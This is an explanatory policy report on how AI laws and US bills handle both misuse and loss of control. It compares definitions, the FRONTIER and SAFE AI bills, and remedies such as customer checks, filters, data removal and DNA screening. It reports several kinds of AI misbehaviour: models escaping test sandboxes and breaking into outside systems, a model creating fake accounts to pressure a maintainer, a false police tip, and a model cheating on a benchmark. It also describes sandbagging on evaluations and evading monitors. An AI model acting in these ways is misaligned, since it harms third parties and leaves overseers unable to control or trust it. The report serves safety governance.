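# AI rules that cover both misuse and loss of control

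## What are misuse and loss of control, and when can one rule cover both?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe in two broad ways. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Loss of control is when a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, who cannot reliably correct or stop it. Both concerns centre on general-purpose models, programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can write text and software and do many other tasks. Lawmakers worry most about frontier models, those at or near the limit of current capability. Many of these now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision.

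Legislators tend to act after something has gone wrong, and the incident usually involves either misuse or loss of control. A law passed after a chatbot-assisted attack may contain nothing useful against a model that escapes its developer's control, or vice versa. Some legal mechanisms protect against both dangers. These mechanisms are risk-agnostic, meaning that their triggers, the problems they address and the powers they give the state apply whichever danger is present. Identifying them requires a closer look at how each kind of harm comes about.

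### The two risks defined

In a hypothetical case of misuse, a man who cannot program wants to shut down a hospital group's computers. He asks an AI system to find a weakness in the hospitals' network and write a program that exploits it. The system complies, he runs the program, and the computers shut down. At every step, the system did what its user wanted.

In a second case, an AI company sets an unreleased agent to work speeding up the company's own software. The agent needs more computing power than it has, so it finds a weakness in the hospital group's network, breaks in, and runs copies of itself on the hospitals' machines. Engineers notice and shut down the original, but the copies keep running and the hospitals' systems go down. This is loss of control, because nobody asked for the attack or can reliably stop it. It involves the same skill and causes the same damage as the first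 case.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), distinguishes misuse from "misalignment" by who has the bad intent. Misuse is a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, while misalignment is the system itself knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend. The researchers define "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases that a model has picked up in training. They draw the line there because defences against bad people differ from defences against bad systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. This matters to lawyers because an inspector who looks only for defects may find none.

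The meaning of loss of control is less settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines it more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which compares the Code with an earlier edition of the safety report, notes that the Code's wording does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. It proposes degrees of loss of control, from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, which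 they can contain at great cost, to a "strict" form that is permanent and may end in human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a still broader definition, under which some control is lost whenever people fail to set a goal, or fail to sense, decide or intervene well enough to reach it.

The wider wording is better for legislators, because a duty that arose only once recovery was impossible would come too late to help anyone. However, Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions encourage "crying wolf" over events that fall well short of loss of control.

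The Code also shows how a regulator can put both risks on one list. It is a voluntary means for companies to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, and its chapter on severe risks is for the most advanced models only. The experts who chaired the drafting, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, explained that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Those companies must always assess four "systemic risks":

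- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Three of the four mainly describe what people might do with a model, although a model out of control could hack or manipulate too.

### The two causal chains

Each kind of disaster needs four things to come together.

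| Link | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do something dangerous | The model can do something dangerous |
| Source of the harmful aim | A malicious person | The model's own propensity |
| Contact with the world | That person gets access to the model | The model has the tools, connections and permissions to act |
| Last barrier | Safeguards against the user fail | Oversight of the model fails |

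The DeepMind plan against misuse follows the left-hand column. Developers first test whether the model has the dangerous capability. If it does not, Shah and colleagues see no need for special protection. If it does, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, limit the capability to vetted users, monitor for abuse, and guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) against theft. A "red team" then plays the attacker and tries to get past these defences. A defence that held at any one point would prevent the harm, but none is that dependable, so developers use several.

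The right-hand column comes largely from Bengio and colleagues, who name three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The capabilities they describe include long-term planning, deception, recognising tests, disabling monitoring, and self-copying.

A propensity is what a model tends to do when it can choose, as distinct from what it is capable of doing. It can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the goal of reaching the spot instead of collecting the coin, and the two goals produced identical behaviour as long as the coin stayed there.

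Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing can try to set up copies of itself, which a customer-service chatbot has no opportunity to do. Some experimental evidence supports treating opportunity as a separate link. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a study of 1,800 agent runs that tested every combination of pressure to reach a goal, the state of the constraints and the presence of an unsafe opportunity. The harmful effect appeared only when constraints were weakened and the agent had an opportunity it could take, and it vanished once the researchers restored the constraint. This suggests that limiting permissions could help manage the risk, though the evidence is weaker for a model that can remove the constraint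 itself.

Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet complete this chain in the severe form they define. By July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) described growing evidence that AI agents violate their instructions, and found that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems were lacking.

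Set side by side, the chains show where a single rule can get a grip. Capability is on both. So is the conduct of the developer, who has no row in the table but has a hand in nearly all of them: the developer decides what to train, how hard to test, whom to let in, which tools to connect and how closely to watch. The user's identity is on the misuse chain alone. A check on customers would have caught the man with the grudge, perhaps, and could not have caught the agent, which had no malicious customer. The model's propensity belongs to loss of control. (A trained habit of refusing harmful requests is a propensity too, in the ordinary sense, but on the misuse chain it does the work of a safeguard.)

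A remedy for one risk can make the other worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Intuitively, a model that does what people want more faithfully will also do so for people who want something terrible. The paper also argues that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and that good governance and outside controls on AI systems seem essential in any case. A statute that only required developers to make models more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of loss of control but increase misuse. Requiring developers to examine both risks and reduce any they find is less prone to this problem.

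### Mixed cases

If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, they can remove the safeguards and use the model for attacks, which is misuse. The developer can no longer correct, monitor or shut down the stolen copy. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, this is loss of control only if the thieves cannot direct the model either.

The distinction between misuse and loss of control hardly matters for prevention, and the European Commission's Code treats the two together. Its term "(self-)exfiltration" covers the removal of weights by an unauthorised person or by the model itself, and its "insider threats" include AI models as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A duty to keep the weights secure therefore helps prevent both dangers. The measures under that duty still differ, since background checks apply only to staff and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) mainly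 restricts the model.

An attacker who releases an autonomous agent is a harder case, because misuse can turn into loss of control. The agent may first hit the attacker's chosen targets, then spread to others and continue after the attacker tries to stop it. Arresting the attacker ends the danger only if the attacker still controls the agent. Some people might even cause loss of control deliberately. Bengio and colleagues consider users who direct a system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good.

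Misuse and loss of control can also combine. In a "prompt injection" attack, somebody hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its own user. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights. They recommend applying the defences against each component in such combinations.

If a rule requires officials to first establish whether an event is misuse or loss of control, they will get stuck on cases that are hard to classify, possibly while the harm is spreading. Legislators can avoid this by tying the rule to an observable fact, such as weights leaving the developer's servers.

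### Four tests for a rule

Whether a given rule covers both risks comes down to four questions:

1. What triggers it?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. What does it make them examine?
4. What can the state then do, and does that power reach internal deployment?

A rule can pass three of these and still fail to protect, because the four work in sequence. Even a perfect examination is useless if the trigger comes after the harm or the state can't act on the result.

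The fourth question covers internal deployment because misuse and loss of control differ most there. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs for other models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) opens with the prediction that the world's most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

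Most would-be attackers are outside the company and have to wait for a model's release or steal its weights, though an employee could misuse an internal system. Loss of control requires no outsider, and the whole sequence of events can happen before the public has heard of the model.

Kwon and Casper found that the European rules and the new laws in California and New York cover companies' internal use of AI systems to some extent, though the two state laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The federal bill they examined allows enforcement only when a company releases a system externally.

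### An example: a duty to test hacking skill

A statute could require developers to test how well a model can break into computer systems. Nearly everyone would regard this as a rule about misuse, but it could also cover loss of control, depending on how it is drafted.

If public release triggers the test, it comes in time to protect the hospitals from the man with the grudge but too late for the second disaster, which happened while the agent was still unreleased. To cover both, the trigger has to come before significant internal use. Even then, one early test may not be enough because, as Kwon and Casper note, companies can retrain and reconnect internal systems continuously, with no new version to mark the change. The European Commission's Code partly addresses this by calling for a full assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at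 points the company can define by time, training compute, or the model's access to users and tools.

The second question is easy to answer here because the duty binds the developer, who is part of both the misuse chain and the loss-of-control chain. A version that bound only customers, such as by requiring proof of identity, would not affect the escaped agent.

The wording of a rule matters most where it specifies what the developer must examine. Hacking skill is relevant to both misuse and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues count offensive capabilities among those that could let a system resist attempts to regain control of it. But a test designed with attackers in mind will usually measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. A model that gives people only modest uplift may still be able to break into networks on its own. Uplift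 tests also don't show whether an agent would break in without being asked if that were the quickest way to finish its task. To cover loss of control, the rule must also require the developer to examine what the agent can do alone with realistic tools and what it tends to do when it meets an obstacle.

It must also allow for a model that recognises the test and underperforms. The Code partly meets these needs by requiring evaluators to match both the skill of likely attackers and the setting in which the company expects to use the model, and to minimise the risk that the model deceives them.

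If the test finds a dangerous level of skill, the developer can train the model to refuse hacking requests and vet customers, and a regulator concerned with misuse might reasonably be satisfied. But neither step restrains a helpful-only version used inside the company. Blocking the release wouldn't either, since the agent in the second story would have stayed inside the company, connected to the internet. The state needs power over internal use, and it needs to know that the agent exists. Outsiders generally won't know unless the law requires the company to tell them. The state could use this power without shutting the agent down. An order to cut the agent's outside network access until the developer had fixed the problem would have protected the hospitals.

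## Which incidents prompted the current American laws and bills, and which risks do they name?

The hospital examples were invented, but in 2026 several real models broke into computers that their developers had not meant them to attack. American legislators were writing AI bills throughout the year, so the texts can show whether the news determined which risks they covered. If it did, legislators should have responded to a scare about hacking skill with rules on misuse, and to escaped models with rules on loss of control.

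### The incidents of 2026

In the first event, in April, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, restricted access to its new Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. The model had done no damage, and Anthropic let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Hacking skill can contribute to both misuse and loss of control, but restricting who can use a model guards mainly against misuse.

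In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington's policy debate that began with the announcement and was most noticeable among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

In July, according to The Framework Podcast (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a sandbox during testing and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reported harm was the intrusion, and the risk was loss of control, since the attack came from a model under test rather than a malicious customer. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, mentions two earlier cases connected with OpenAI: one in May involving RubyGems, a public store of software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Both became known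 only some time afterwards.

Anthropic then disclosed, between 30 July and 9 September, four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It reached this judgment even though the incidents were partly due to human error and the models had arguably only done what the exercise asked, but on real systems. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

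Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). At least three developers had therefore made much the same mistake with much the same result, which makes it harder to blame one badly run laboratory.

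A July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides better evidence about propensity. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So a mistaken belief about the target probably doesn't explain the behaviour, unless the model thought the warning was part of a test. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left internet access on, so the result is weaker evidence about the product customers use.

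In the last case, also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No user had asked for the tip, so this too counts as loss of control, though in a very mild form.

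As far as anyone has reported, none of these models permanently escaped its developer's reach. So none of the cases was loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, and on Stix and colleagues' scale they look like "deviation", the mildest degree. But propensity and opportunity, the middle links of that causal chain, did occur together outside a laboratory exercise. The police tip also shows that a developer may be unable to correct a model simply because it hasn't noticed what the model did.

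### The state laws came first

California and New York had passed laws before any of this happened. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, by State Senator Scott Wiener, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in December 2025. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

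No AI catastrophe prompted California's SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but his veto message conceded that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction and a model that evades its developer's control.

### The federal bills

Congress has passed none of the following bills. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

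| Bill | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Discussion draft, June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, with Trahan and four others | Introduced in the House, 23 July; Trahan issued a revised version in November without Obernolte |
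| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican), Don Beyer (Democrat) | Outline, 19 November; discussion draft, early December |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Announced in the Senate, 3 December |

The Great American AI Act came out between the Mythos announcement and the OpenAI incident. It combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on some state AI laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on the states. His comments came more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach drew attention to loss of control.

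The AI Kill Switch Act has the clearest link to an incident. It appeared within days of the OpenAI breach, and Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) presented it as a response. The bill would mainly require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

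FRONTIER's origins are more mixed. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had five original co-sponsors. One of them, Erin Houchin, cited the escape in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), pointing to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". But most of the bill predates the escape. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* treats it as the core of the June draft with an emergency power attached. Another co-sponsor, Scott Peters, credited the improvements since June to researchers, experts and civil society advocates, and didn't mention the incident. The printed text is dated 22 July, which left very little time to redesign the bill after the escape.

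The July version of FRONTIER would also have put some of the state laws at risk. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws that its limits on state regulation targeted. But by December, none of the three main bills under consideration, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER, would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

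The sponsors of the other two bills had the summer's incidents in mind. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that AI companies were policing themselves even as their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had warned in September about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the MONITOR Act in December. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI and MONITOR the strongest and most comprehensive bills to date, and rank SAFE AI first.

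The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representative Whitesides has promoted, responds to a statement rather than an incident. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for help developing the means to slow automated AI development. The bill would have the government track how far AI systems can develop their own successors.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

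Much of a frontier AI law depends on how it defines catastrophic risk, because a developer's safety framework need not address a danger that falls outside the definition.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) first requires a foreseeable and material risk. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must be likely to contribute materially to very large harm from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. The table compares this with the June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

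| Clause | June draft | FRONTIER, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance | Help, not publicly available, in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same, with cyber weapons added |
| Unsupervised criminal conduct | With no meaningful human oversight or intervention: a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if an individual did it | The same |
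| Evading control | The model evades the control of its developer or a user | The same |
| Scale | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same |
| Must the harm come from a single incident? | No | Yes |
| Exclusions | Lawful federal activity | Lawful federal activity; information available in similar form elsewhere; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

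The weapons clause is about misuse. It covers only help that isn't publicly available, which makes it close to a test of uplift. The June draft was published two months after the Mythos announcement, but it arguably left out the kind of misuse that Mythos had made people worry about. The man in the first hospital example gets a hacking program from an AI system and runs it himself. A hacking program isn't a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and his attack isn't easily described as conduct without human oversight, because he is overseeing it. FRONTIER mostly closes this gap by adding "cyber weapon", although its list of definitions doesn't explain the term.

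The clause on unsupervised conduct is the most useful of the three here because it can apply to both misuse and loss of control. It covers the agent that broke into the hospitals without being asked, and would also cover an agent that an attacker released and left to run. Officials would not have to work out whose idea the attack was, which may be impossible in the mixed cases. They would still have to decide how much supervision is "meaningful", which could be difficult if an attacker checks in once a day.

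But its list of crimes is short. If an agent with permission to run a power station wrecked the machinery and nobody was hurt, that would not be murder, assault, extortion or theft, and perhaps not a cyberattack either if the agent used only the access it already had. The third clause would have to cover this case.

That third clause names loss of control most directly. It applies if the model evades either its developer or a user, so it still applies when the developer could control the model but its customer could not. However, "evading" suggests that the model actively escapes, while the European Commission's broader definition also covers people who lose control through their own neglect.

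FRONTIER's list of developer activities also helps here because "development, storage, use" covers a model that never leaves the company, such as the unreleased agent in the second hospital example. The June draft referred only to harm resulting from a frontier model. That wording is broad enough to include internal use, but a court would have to infer this.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that the June federal draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely aligned with those in SB 53 and RAISE, but lacked the single-incident condition that both state laws contained. FRONTIER brought the federal text back into line with the state laws on this point.

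### Harm that builds up slowly

The single-incident condition suits a released pathogen or an attack on a power grid. It suits loss of control less well, because a model that people cannot stop may do its damage in many places over a long time. If copies of an escaped agent stole $20 million from each of 200 companies over two years, the total would be $4 billion, four times the threshold. But if each theft were a separate incident, each would reach only 2% of the threshold. Under the June draft, the thefts would have counted together.

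A regulator might reasonably answer that the escape was the incident and the thefts were its consequences. FRONTIER's July text doesn't rule out this reading, since it doesn't define where one incident ends and the next begins. But a developer facing heavy penalties would argue for the narrower reading.

In other cases there may be no incident. A company could hand more and more decisions to its AI systems until its staff could no longer check or reverse them, even though no model had evaded anybody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* would count this as lost control because people could no longer sense what was going on and intervene. FRONTIER would count it only if it created a foreseeable risk of one later event that caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and involved one of the three kinds of conduct.

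The definition of property narrows the scope further, because it includes intangible property but excludes losses in the value of equity. An AI system that caused a stock market crash could therefore destroy a great deal of wealth without coming near the threshold.

The definition concerns risk, so the law can apply before 50 people have died, and a small breach can be evidence of a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion, as reported, fell far short of mass casualties, but a model that can break into one company might be able to break into a hospital network. The problem is that under these laws the developer makes this inference first, and it can more easily dismiss a risk as too speculative to be "foreseeable and material" when the harm depends on a long chain of events. For example, a model might weaken the company's monitoring, and a successor model might exploit the weakness a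 year later.

There is still a decent argument for keeping the single-incident condition. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular models. If a law added up every fraud, accident and suicide to which a model had contributed, almost any successful product would eventually pass 50 casualties, and the category of catastrophic risk would no longer distinguish between products. Legislators could keep the condition and still cover slow loss of control by treating all harm from one continuous loss of control as a single incident. The agent's thefts would then count together, while unrelated misuse by thousands of customers would not.

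FRONTIER partly makes up for the omission by requiring developers to report a separate list of "critical safety incidents", which includes loss of control of a model with no minimum number of casualties. The state laws require actual harm, as FPF noted when it compared them with the June draft. Under FRONTIER, the government could therefore learn of a gradual or harmless loss of control, but the bill's emergency power still requires a catastrophic risk, the definition of which includes the single-incident condition.

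Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE AI as the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, require companies to limit how quickly capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A company that gradually handed its research over to AI could break such a rule even if nobody had been hurt and no model had evaded control. However, most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time if the worry is that AI research will speed up.

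### Did scope follow trigger?

The incidents of 2026 mostly did not prompt the definitions. California's law already contained all three clauses on conduct in 2025, and the two that deal with autonomous models did not change after those incidents.

The changes that legislators did make fit poorly with the theory that a single event can closely shape a bill. The June draft omitted cyber weapons even though it followed a scare about hacking. FRONTIER appeared in the same week as news of an escaped model, but its text widened the misuse clause and added a condition that mainly weakens coverage of slow loss of control. The drafters had probably settled the wording before they heard of the escape. If so, that is another reason to doubt the theory, at least when legislators already have a draft.

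The risks named in the Senate talks match the preceding incidents even less closely. In September John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By then the public had heard about escaped models from several companies, and a coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), cited the summer's loss-of-control incidents as grounds for binding federal standards. Yet *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Cruz described the work as addressing catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which are usually associated with misuse. The negotiators had published no text, and the bill may turn out broader than Cruz's summary.

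The incidents had more influence on timing and on the choice of remedies. Bullock credits the Mythos announcement with changing the federal debate, and the OpenAI breach was in the news on the day two bills were introduced. SAFE AI would have government evaluators test models before internal use and before release, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Both provisions fit the summer's incidents, in which models attacked outsiders during testing. The Kill Switch Act also responds to an escape, by providing a way to turn the model off, but its legal power would cover more than escapes. As Congressman Ted Lieu describes the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the slowdown or shutdown of a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", which would include a model in the hands of a terrorist as well as one that had escaped.

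## Which AI remedies deal with misuse only?

After an AI-assisted attack, legislators would probably focus first on how the attacker got access to the model and where he bought his materials. Some already think this way. When Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office in June about AI and biosafety, he mentioned "the synthesis and trade of nucleic acids", the family of molecules that includes DNA, in his first sentence.

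The table places the likeliest remedies on the misuse chain and gives their effect on a model that acts on its own.

| Remedy | Where it acts on the misuse chain | Effect on a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for users | The malicious person | Almost none |
| Identity checks on customers | That person's access | Some, if the model must rent computers or buy supplies |
| Release to vetted users only | That person's access | Little, because the developer still runs the model |
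| Export controls | Access by foreign states and companies | Little |
| Refusal training and misuse filters | The last barrier | Depends on whether they cover actions as well as requests |
| Removing dangerous training data | Capability | Real, but modest so far |
| Screening DNA orders | Between the model's help and the weapon | Real, but only if the model needs DNA |

### Remedies that depend on who the user is

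New criminal penalties for users would deal mainly with misuse, because they work by deterring people. Hacking a hospital and releasing a pathogen are already serious crimes, so the new penalties would mostly lengthen sentences or let prosecutors step in earlier. The threat of prison doesn't deter a model, and if an agent escapes human control, there might be no guilty user to prosecute. A law that also punished recklessness could cover a few cases of loss of control, such as when someone gives an agent far too much freedom and leaves it unsupervised.

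Identity checks apply a little more to loss of control. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that never passed, would have made sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing collect each foreign customer's name, internet address, location and ultimate owner, and report anyone who might threaten national security. An escaped agent trying to rent machines for copies of itself would have faced these checks too. But an agent with a stolen American identity might have passed as exempt, and the agent in the hospital example, which broke into other people's machines, would never have dealt with a seller.

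An AI company's checks on its own customers do less against loss of control, because a model running inside the company doesn't need an account. The same goes for restricted release, which Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Fewer copies at work mean fewer chances for one to go wrong, but the organisations most likely to pass vetting are those with important systems to defend, and they may well connect the model to those systems. Several of the summer's break-ins happened during developers' own tests, where vetting customers would have made no difference. Nobody can restrict an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, says such models' growing hacking skill poses "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

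Export controls apply the same idea to whole countries. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Jim Banks and five colleagues from both parties introduced in April, would require a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern". At least 30 days before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the final user would not support that country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. This procedure concerns the buyer's loyalties, and officials could complete it without asking whether the buyer could keep control of a model trained on the chips.

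Fewer chips abroad could mean fewer powerful models there that might escape. But American companies could still buy the chips, and their models were responsible for most of the known break-ins of 2026.

Governments can also control exports of software. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), China proposed in October to ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Such a rule would keep the technology from some foreign attackers, but it would remain in use at home, where it could still go out of control.

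### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Many also add a filter, a separate program that reads what users type and what the model answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. These defences work best when there is a harmful request to catch. The unreleased agent in the hospital example had an innocent instruction, to speed up the company's software, and a filter on instructions would have let that instruction through.

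Refusal training might still help against loss of control if it gave the model a general reluctance to do harm. The UK AI Security Institute's July test is discouraging on this point, because Claude Mythos 5 could call an attack harmful and still carry it out. But the cyber safeguards were off, so the test can't show how many attacks they would have stopped.

A filter that reads the model's actions can also guard against loss of control. If it checks every command that an agent sends to another computer and blocks the ones that look like a break-in, it works whether the user or the model decided to break in. The same kind of software can therefore guard against misuse alone or against both risks, depending on where the company installs it. A law that required filters only on public products would miss the helpful-only models that companies run internally. A duty to monitor agents' actions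 wherever they run would cover those models, although a capable model might learn to disguise what it was doing.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. AsiaOne reported that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyber-related data left in, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

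The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. They probably didn't have a larger effect because Moonshot had kept the model's general coding skill, which is useful for hacking.

Removing hacking data applies to both misuse and loss of control, because a model that can't exploit a flaw can't do it for a criminal or on its own initiative. It is less clear how much safety a score of 81% provides, because the much weaker K3 was already a concern. Government testers found K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Constantin notes that in August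 K3 also escaped from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing hacking data doesn't directly address a propensity to cheat.

People can also restore data that developers removed. The developers of Evo, an AI model for biological design, left harmful viral data out of its training, but users restored it by training the model further, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, could try the same. A runaway model would have to retrain a copy of itself, which takes data, computing power and time, and would be hard to do unnoticed unless the model already had the job of launching training runs. So although data removal is meant to prevent misuse, it may hold up better against loss of control than against a determined attacker.

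The choice of data matters too. A legislature worried only about terrorists would list material on pathogens and malware. It would have no reason to list descriptions of how companies test and monitor their models, which are of little use to terrorists but could help a model avoid detection.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening is the narrow remedy with the most support, though it also overlaps with loss of control. Scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from strands of DNA more than two decades ago, and companies now make DNA to order. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes this as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that an order shows what the customer wants and who the customer is. The supplier can compare the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous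 pathogens and toxins, check that the customer is legitimate, and refuse or report a suspicious order.

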